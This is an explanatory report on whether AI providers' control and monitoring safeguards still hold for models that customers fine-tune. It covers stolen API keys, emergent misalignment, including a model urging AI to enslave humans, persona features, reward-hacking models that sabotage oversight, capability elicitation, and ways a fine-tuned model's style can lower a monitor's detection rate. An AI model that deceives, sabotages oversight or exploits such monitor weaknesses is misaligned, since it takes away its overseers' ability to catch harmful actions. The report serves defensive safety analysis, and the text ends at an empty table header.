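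An honest company can also send hostile requests unknowingly if someone steals its API key, the secret code its software uses to identify its account to the provider. Anyone who has the key can use the account. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A politically motivated intruder ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In the cases Anthropic describes, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's. Customers often make theft easier by accidentally leaving keys in public code or in apps.

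A stolen key saves the thief money and makes the activity appear to come from the key's owner. A provider that trusts the insurer because of its clean record could be trusting whoever found the insurer's key. None of these operations needed a misaligned model, so they are evidence of the threat from a hostile customer using an aligned model, but they don't show how often a hostile customer and a misaligned model would occur together.

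### What a hostile fine-tuner can reach

*Beyond Training* rates 20 safeguards and other governance mechanisms against four kinds of adversary: the developer, the deployer, the end user and the fine-tuner. It rates each mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against each adversary at three levels of resources.

Whether a safeguard holds against a customer who fine-tunes the model depends largely on where it operates. Customers can train away a model's refusals, but not the classifiers, rate limits and account suspensions that the provider controls. Rules enforced by the software around the model, such as restrictions on its tools, can survive training, but a customer who writes their own harness can remove them.

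The survey's individual ratings look harsher than this. It rates output filtering as inadequate against a fine-tuner with medium resources. It rates permission rules, sandboxing and off-switches as partial against the same fine-tuner, and inadequate against one with high resources. The rating for off-switches seems odd, because a provider can suspend an account however the customer has trained the model. The rating is low because the survey uses a deliberately cautious rule, which gives these mechanisms no credit for the parts outside the model that would still work. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether suspension works, and it is more useful to look at where each mechanism is located.

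The mechanisms do best against end users with few resources, against whom 13 of the 20 are adequate. None is adequate against a state-level deployer, which can run a model on its own machines. These ratings are one author's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were to use, but not how well they would withstand an adversary.

### Identity checks and safety identifiers

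Rate limits and suspensions apply to accounts, so they are much less effective if a banned customer can open another one. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for official business records, a government-issued ID or both before it grants access to certain models and features. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This rule is stricter than when the scheme appeared in April 2025, when one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew (2025). Customers who fail the check keep the access they already have. Anthropic can demand identification when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that don't provide it.

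These checks make large operations more expensive. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reached Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If each account had required a different person, Moonshot would have needed 5,380 real or convincingly forged identities. But one criminal in Anthropic's report had automated ways to pass identity checks on other online services, and a stolen key belongs to a customer who may already have passed the check. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that anyone who considered such a check sufficient would have "a false sense of security".

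A customer's identity also doesn't establish its intentions. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. OpenAI therefore requires separate approval for its specialised cyber models through a limited-access programme.

Safety identifiers are meant for honest customers who have a few bad end users. Each identifier is a code that the customer attaches to a request to show which user sent it. Each user keeps the same code, which the customer can create by scrambling the username so that the provider doesn't learn the person's name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers for products with individual users but does not require them.

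Customers still have a good reason to send identifiers. If suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation that doesn't use them. If the organisation does use them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If the insurer attached an identifier to each claimant's letters, the provider could block a single dishonest claimant while the other claims went ahead.

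The customer assigns the codes, however, so a hostile customer can make them meaningless. Even an honest customer has to stop blocked users from registering again under another name. Some warnings also go to the customer, which is little use if the customer is the attacker. They are more useful if someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer may learn of the theft from the warning and can then revoke the key.

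### How far a provider can trust its customers

Most customers are probably honest, and an honest customer has strong reasons to stop a misaligned agent, since the customer's own data and money are at risk. OpenAI attributed deliberate misuse of its API to "a small minority of developers" when it introduced identity checks, and it expects its cyber safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic. Treating every customer as a suspect can also lead a provider to flag many honest ones. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are hostile, and a screening system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 hostile customers and 999 honest ones, so more than 90% of the flagged customers are honest.

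This is a good argument for letting customers define their own tasks and handle most alerts about their own systems. It is much weaker for outcomes that the provider forbids everywhere, because a few hostile customers can do a lot of damage to people who never bought the product. For those outcomes, the provider needs at least one safeguard that works without the customer's cooperation.

Honest customers don't share all of the provider's interests either. The insurer would want to know at once if its model had deleted claims or paid false ones. It has less reason to look for valid claims that the model refused, because each refusal saves it money.

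## What fine-tuning does to a model's behaviour

A customer can also make a model less safe by accident. Companies usually fine-tune a model to get a house style or better results on one type of task, and they expect its other habits, such as refusing to help with fraud, to stay the same. Researchers have been testing this since 2023 and have found that fine-tuning often changes those habits too.

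### Harmless data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers and repeated the test.

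| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (text) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (text) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The prompt stayed the same within each comparison, so it can't explain the increase. Both models became more willing to help with malware, fraud and political campaigning than with most other prohibited uses. For Llama, larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally led to a greater loss of safety, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues also found that a customer can deliberately remove a model's refusals cheaply.

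Both models are now old, but the effect has not disappeared. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school-level maths problems still weakened safety substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. These models are small and much weaker than the ones companies sell for agent work.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes one explanation, which is that safety training mainly shapes the start of an answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. An answer that starts with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure" usually gives the help the user asked for. Safety training can therefore work mostly by making refusing openings more likely. Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 99% of harmful requests,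 and the opening always decides the rest of the answer. A customer then trains it on thousands of answers that go straight to the task, and it opens with a refusal on only 80%. Harmful answers would rise from 1% to 20%, even if nothing else about the model had changed.

If this account is right, safety training that reaches further into the answer should be harder to undo. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe words at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average was 3.3 on the paper's scale with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged method that starts with easier examples.

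*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead locates the weakness in a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals. According to the paper, harmless fine-tuning disrupts this mechanism, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but can be recovered. The two accounts are compatible, since both describe refusal as depending on a small part of what the model has learned.

### Emergent misalignment

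A model that has lost its refusals still needs someone to ask it for something harmful. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning can also make a model behave harmfully without such a request. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends that work. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new examples.

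Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

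Betley and colleagues used three controls to find out what caused the emergent misalignment. Models trained in the same way on secure code did not become misaligned like this, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The content of the answers therefore can't be the whole cause, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind them matters. The third control used models trained to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but did not show the same broad misconduct. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a provider that tests a customer's model only for refusals could miss emergent misalignment entirely.

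The 20% figure is at the high end. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked the eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Misalignment also increased when Betley and colleagues asked for answers as code, a format closer to the training data.

### A character trait in the weights

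In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They first tested whether the effect extended beyond code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each dataset caused broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, while correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

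To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features (2.1 million in this case), many of which people can interpret. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and tested each by strengthening it in the original model. Ten stood out, and the most powerful of these was most active on text by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

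A model may learn many characters from the text it first trains on. Training on bad answers would then strengthen the characters who would give them, along with everything else those characters tend to do. In a toy calculation, suppose the model starts out 99% "helpful assistant" and 1% "malicious character", and that the assistant would write a given piece of insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious character 50%. After training on one such example, the probability of the malicious character rises to 34%, and after two it rises to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, a helpful assistant would be just as likely to write it as the malicious character, so the probabilities would not change. Training doesn't literally compute these probabilities, but the calculation fits the result of the control experiment in which users requested the code.

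Two later papers support this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and other interventions brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the original model's internal activity on a question to partly predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it, as one would expect if the tendency existed before fine-tuning. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence that the effect leaves a stable internal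 signature.

### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then repeated this with a different random seed. They counted a model as consistently affected only if the version trained on insecure code was significantly worse both times. Two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect once.

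Other open models have given weak results too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dickson in which the misalignment rate stayed well under 1%. But insecure code is a fairly mild trigger. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned on their test. Some of this misalignment is unsurprising, because the test included questions about people's safety.

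The broadest comparison is the most recent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each kind of misconduct, they expressed the change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

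**Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)**

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
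| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but the training may have had less influence on Qwen3.8-27B. That model has an unusual design, and the low-rank adapter reached the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma-4-31B looks safe on average but not on deception. The models' deception rates were already between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning. From a starting rate of 60%, a shift of 0.425 would mean a rise to 77%. Ministral, the worst case, also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

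Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, whereas an older study by Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the largest model in the newer study has 70 billion parameters and the consistent cases in the older one were all above 200 billion. The older finding is more relevant to a provider selling very large models.

The control results may be the most useful part of both papers for ordinary customers. When Domingues and colleagues trained matching versions of the models on the same prompts with good answers, the models' behaviour barely changed. An insurer whose 20,000 letters are mostly sound is therefore unlikely to end up with a broadly misaligned model, but its model could still stop refusing some harmful requests, as in the tests with Alpaca and Dolly.

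The share of bad data that causes misalignment depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000 and saw misalignment once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, when the model's answers still looked normal. If a quarter of the insurer's old letters had wrongly refused valid claims, the health result would be a reason to worry, but not a prediction, because the health answers were synthetic. In the same study, incorrect data written by people made models broadly misaligned only if the models were also becoming slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

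### What reduces the damage

The simplest remedy is to add examples of safe behaviour to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and got about half of the lost safety back. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods and had the most consistent success with carefully selected safety data, even when it added only 5%. With unselected data, larger amounts made the model's answers less coherent. Other approaches change the training process or repair the model afterwards:

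| Measure | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca (Qi and colleagues) | Harmfulness rate of 19.7% instead of 31.8% | The original rate was 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better |
| Stopping training early (Schreiber and Goldstein) | No significant misalignment from insecure code in 5 of 7 affected runs, with at least 90% of the task learned | Never worked as well for medical advice |
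| Training in much smaller steps (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 76.5% less misalignment in GPT-4o, with 97.7% of task performance kept | One setting tested |
| Further training on 120 examples of secure code (Wang and colleagues) | Misalignment in GPT-4o down to 0.1% | Some types of misconduct did not fully return to their original level |

Early stopping works when the model learns the task before the misconduct. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would be enough, based on experiments with a single 32-billion-parameter model. Schreiber and Goldstein have broader evidence, but their method requires saved copies of the model from different points in training. They note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide these. The provider could check the copies itself, but a customer whose task is close to the misconduct, such as writing bad medical advice to test students, would still have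 to give up some performance.

The quick repair with 120 examples may be less reliable than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned models also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad answers differed in length. After they evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The OpenAI result may not have the same flaw, but a provider should check for it before relying on the method.

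More seriously, a remedy can hide misconduct from the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common measures: diluting bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, much as users requested insecure code in the experiment by Betley and colleagues. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, earlier work with this method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%. All three measures reduced misalignment overall, but some of it came back when the prompt contained certain cues, which were hard to predict. A fine-tuned insurance model could therefore pass a provider's standard questions and still misbehave on a particular type of claims letter.

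### From answers to actions

Nearly all of these experiments score a model's written answers to questions, whereas control evaluations concern what an agent does with its tools. A model that praises dictators in conversation might still process claims correctly. Betley and colleagues say that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) addresses the question more directly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic multi-turn records of an agent using tools, some of which involved misconduct, and then placed it in fictional scenarios where it could misbehave. The share of runs in which it leaked information rose from 4.6% to about 24%, and filtering the training data made no meaningful difference. However, blackmail stayed below 3%, and tests for scheming found none, before or after training.

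Wang and colleagues trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on real programming problems by collecting the reward without solving the task. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which bears directly on control. A customer who uses reinforcement fine-tuning with a badly designed grader could accidentally reward the same kind of cheating. If the insurer's grader gave points for closing claims quickly, for instance, the model might learn to close them without reading the attachments.

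None of these studies fine-tuned a leading commercial model from 2026, so they are poor evidence about those systems. The age of the models they tested matters less for OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers, who have been using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, among other models. Betley and colleagues found the effect most clearly in those two models.

### More attempts against the same safeguards

A control claim already allows for a hostile model, so none of these findings refutes one. Testers who assumed the model would attack at every opportunity may have tested something harder than emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues describe as diffuse and without a goal. A red team plans its attacks, so a monitor that can stop it should also stop the clumsier model, as long as fine-tuning hasn't also given the model new abilities or changed how its actions look.

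A safety case that relies on harmful attempts being rare can fail if fine-tuning makes them more common. At 4,000 letters a week and 15 actions per letter, the insurer's model takes about 3.1 million actions a year. If one action in a million is a harmful attempt, there are about three attempts a year. A monitor that detects 95% of attempts has about a 14% chance of missing at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. If fine-tuning raised the frequency to one in 100,000, there would be about 31 attempts a year, and the chance of missing at least one would rise to 79% even though the monitor's detection rate had not changed.

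The insurer can avoid most of this increase by shutting the model down the first time the monitor catches a real attempt. A harmful action can then get through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 5% chance of happening however many attempts would have followed. But the insurer's reviewers would have to recognise the real alert among about 600 false alarms a week, assuming a false-positive rate of 1%.

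Lost refusals matter more directly when the customer or an end user is hostile, because the model's refusal is then one of the barriers to misuse. Given 1,000 harmful requests like those in the test by Qi and colleagues, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo would give about 55 fully harmful answers and the version trained on Alpaca about 318. A provider's filter that catches 95% of such answers would miss about 3 from the original model and about 16 from the fine-tuned one.

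## Whether worst-case testing already covers a fine-tuned model

A provider could accept all of these findings and still argue that it has nothing new to test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a method in which a human red team controls every untrusted model in the test scenario. The provider could argue that this already tests the safeguards against a more determined attacker than a model that learned bad behavior from its training data.

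### An argument in five premises

The argument is that the evaluation already covers the customer's model. The evaluation aims to show that no course of action open to an attacker with a given level of skill and a given knowledge of the safeguards leads to an unacceptable outcome with a probability above ε. If that attacker could have done the same thing as a fine-tuned model *m′*, the bound applies, whatever the reason for *m′*'s behavior. This includes blunders, since a deliberate attacker could have sent the same call that deleted PocketOS's data.

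The conclusion, Pr(*U* | *m′*, *P*, *E*) ≤ ε, needs five premises:

1. *m′* is no more capable than the tested attacker at any skill that helps to bring about *U*.
2. *m′* knows no more about the safeguards than the attacker did.
3. The monitor detects harmful actions by *m′* at least as reliably as it detected the attacker's.
4. *m′* works in the tested environment, with the same tools, data and permissions.
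5. *U* means the same for the customer as it did in the evaluation.

None of the premises mentions the model's goals, so emergent misalignment alone doesn't contradict any of them.

The argument has the same weakness as the evaluation. A red team can only try the attacks it thinks of and has time for, so the true worst case may be worse than the tested one. This is also true of the original model, but it is a reason not to dismiss a small gain in skill from fine-tuning as harmless.

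Fine-tuning can teach a model anything in the customer's files, which may include descriptions of the safeguards. A provider can largely account for this in advance by giving the red team its full documentation, since the model is unlikely to learn more than that from a customer's data. But the red team can't study safeguards that a customer adds later, such as the insurer's limit on nightly payments.

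Monitor accuracy is less secure, because a monitor may score the same action differently when the model writes in a new style. The environment stays the same if a customer only fine-tunes, but most customers also build a harness. The definition of harm holds for outcomes the provider forbids everywhere, but not for outcomes that only the customer forbids. Fine-tuning most directly threatens the assumption about capability, because customers usually pay for it to make the model better at something.

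### Skills that fine-tuning brings out or adds

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill or bring out one that ordinary prompts don't reveal, which evaluators call capability elicitation. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. Greenblatt and colleagues note that even the second definition leaves out capabilities that only someone with fine-tuning access could easily draw out. A provider that tests only with prompts could therefore miss skills that its fine-tuning customers can reach.

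To measure how easily fine-tuning recovers hidden skill, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned them without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one recognisable group of problems also unlocked performance on others. The method worked less well when the demonstrations were often wrong or when the model couldn't imitate them.

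This lets testers uncover hidden skill with little effort, but a customer can also uncover it without meaning to. The experiment used small models and skills that researchers had hidden artificially, so it doesn't show how much hidden skill a commercial model has. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that elicitation of this kind doesn't measure what a model gains from tools, a harness or a training run large enough to teach it something new.

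Work on specialised security models gives some idea of how much further training can add. In the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a small model's score from 69.5% to 75.3% on one cybersecurity benchmark and from 64.4% to 70.4% on another. The model gained 36 and 45 points on two tests of multi-step reasoning outside the specific training tasks. These larger gains may partly reflect better-formatted answers, but a provider that tested only the trained subject would have missed them.

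Earlier training also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. In *MiST* (2026), models first trained on cybersecurity material reached higher accuracy after reinforcement learning than models without that training. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly refines skills a model already partly has. A customer who combines both kinds of training might therefore make the model more capable than a tester who tried only one would.

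Modest gains matter most when an attack has many steps. If a model must get ten steps right and has a 60% success rate per step, the whole attack works 0.6% of the time. At 75% per step, it works 5.6% of the time, about nine times as often. If the safeguards did well in the evaluation partly because the attacker kept making mistakes, that result does not show that they would work against the improved model.

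It helps the provider that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the attacker used in testing rather than with the original model. If skilled people planned the attacks, a customer's model could improve considerably and still be a weaker attacker than they were. This margin is smallest in fields where the original model was already as good as the red team.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

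In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, knowing it could not withdraw them later. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of such a release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could before releasing it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, they trained one version of the model to stop refusing, another to be as good as possible at biology with a web browser, and a third to solve hacking exercises on a command line.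 They compared the results with OpenAI's o3 and with leading open-weight models of the time. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" capability level, at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
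| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

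Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On the long-answer biology test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the human expert baseline. Much of that gain probably came from skill the model already had. The model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on data made for that task.

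Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking skill. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble with tools. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised, because the model had already had extensive training as an agent. Fine-tuning may add less in areas where the provider has already trained the model heavily than in a specialised field it has neglected.

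OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. The study involved no monitor, so it wasn't a control evaluation, but it shows how a provider could support the premise about capability. To make it more likely that customers' models stay below the tested level, the provider can raise that level to what a well-funded fine-tuner could reach. Few customers would spend a million dollars on computing for one fine-tuning job.

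The study had limits besides money. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their harnesses simple, and that further pre-training might have given the model more knowledge. They also left out self-improvement, the third field OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the High level and fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

### What the outside reviewers questioned

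Because the fine-tuning took so many resources, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. One assessor, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's capabilities but only two of the six on additional evaluations.

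METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how close either model was to the High thresholds.

The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

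METR also describes a case that the threat model excluded, in which a biology start-up retrains the model heavily and then releases the weights. Apart from releasing the weights, the start-up resembles an ambitious fine-tuning customer. It has no bad intentions, but it wants the model to be as good at biology as possible and may have more specialised data than OpenAI's researchers did.

### Later tests

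Thinking Machines, which sells the Tinker fine-tuning service, ran a similar but narrower test in 2026 on two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models do. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) presents models fine-tuned this way as a way to estimate latent capability, meaning what the model can already do once its refusals are gone. They are weaker evidence about what a customer could add through specialised training. The company also acknowledges that selling fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary access does, although a provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

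Meta used something close to the set-inclusion argument in August 2026. In its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta infers that Muse Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks are moderate or lower because the model is broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which already had that rating. This makes sense for the model as released, but a version fine-tuned for hacking could overtake Muse Spark at hacking while remaining weaker overall. Meta's biology results show how much rankings can vary between skills. Muse Glimmer scores 41.5% on a molecular biology test, behind Gemma 4's 50.6%, but 80.2% on a laboratory protocol test, ahead of Gemma 4's 75.8%.

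Open-weight developers often ask whether a release would add to existing risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares Beam's biology results with those of 12 other open models. Beam ranked eighth of the 13 on the molecular biology test. That comparison can help justify publishing the weights, but a control claim requires comparing the customer's model with the attacker the provider tested. The customer's model could be no more useful to criminals than models they can already download and still be more capable than the red team assumed.

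The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. However, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously when people can realistically tamper with a model.

Another option is to make dangerous skills harder to add. The Singapore Consensus cites a study in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the pre-training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning those skills than safeguards added later. OpenAI had less success when it roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. With its refusals removed, the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount. Halving the data is a much milder step than removing the dangerous parts,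 so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Two fine-tuning jobs at the insurer

The insurer first trained the model on 20,000 claims letters. Suppose the insurer now wants to move 30 years of claims records to a new system. It uses reinforcement fine-tuning to teach the model to write and run the database scripts. The grader awards points when automated tests show that a batch of records moved correctly.

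| Premise | Style training on letters | Reinforcement training on database work |
|---|---|---|
| Capability no greater than tested | Probably holds for outcomes forbidden everywhere | Doubtful, because the training rewards skills an attacker could use |
| No extra information about the safeguards | Holds if the letters don't describe them | Needs checking, because scripts and logs may describe them |
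| Same monitor accuracy | Needs measuring | Needs measuring, especially on unfamiliar scripts |
| Same environment | Unaffected by training, but the insurer's harness already breaks it | The same |
| Same definition of harm | Holds for the provider's list only | The same |

The letters contain nothing about command lines or network security, so they are unlikely to make the model better at stealing weights or breaking into other systems. But they show which claims the insurer's staff pay without asking questions, which could help a misaligned model make false payments look routine. The provider's evaluation didn't cover false payments, so the insurer would have to test for them itself.

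The database job is harder to defend, even though its purpose is just as ordinary. It rewards the model for carrying out long sequences of commands, recovering from errors and changing thousands of records without breaking anything. These skills could also help the model tamper with records or with the harness.

The provider could rerun its capability tests on the new version, but a short test might not show whether that version is more capable than the strongest attacker in the evaluation. Suppose the attacker solved 30% of 200 tasks and the insurer's model solves 34%. If the provider treats the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +13 points. The model may be no better than the attacker, or it may have improved enough to make a ten-step attack several times more likely to succeed.

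The provider does not need to find out whether either job made the model malicious, because the red team already assumed the worst about intent. For the database job, it has to show that the model is no more capable than the attacker it tested. To avoid doing this separately for every customer, it could train its own test models on database and security work for longer than its service allows, then repeat the control evaluation with them. Models from smaller jobs in those fields would then probably be no more skilled than the ones tested, but the provider would still have to check that its monitor works on each customer's version.

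## How a monitor's scores shift on a fine-tuned model's outputs

Customers often fine-tune a model to change how it writes, and this can change how a monitor scores its actions and, in some systems, its written reasoning. The insurer wanted its model to sound like its claims staff, but the provider measured the monitor's detection rate on a model that didn't write that way.

### Setting the threshold

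To set a threshold, the provider runs the original model on ordinary tasks and has the monitor score several thousand harmless actions. The provider then decides what false alarm rate its reviewers can handle. If that rate is 1% and the monitor scored 10,000 harmless actions, the threshold is about the 100th-highest score. The detection rate is the share of the red team's harmful actions that score above the threshold.

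In an invented example, the monitor's scores for harmless and harmful actions each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The harmless mean is 0 and the harmful mean is 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate and detects 75% of harmful actions. After the insurer fine-tunes the model, the harmless mean rises to 0.5 and the harmful mean falls to 2.5.

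Both changes are plausible. The monitor may treat the original model's usual style as normal, so unfamiliar claims jargon looks a little suspicious even when it is harmless. Letters about arson, injuries and fraud also contain alarming words. A false payment, on the other hand, may look less suspicious when the model justifies it in the style of 20,000 genuine letters. For 100,000 harmless actions a day, the results are:

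| Model and threshold | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
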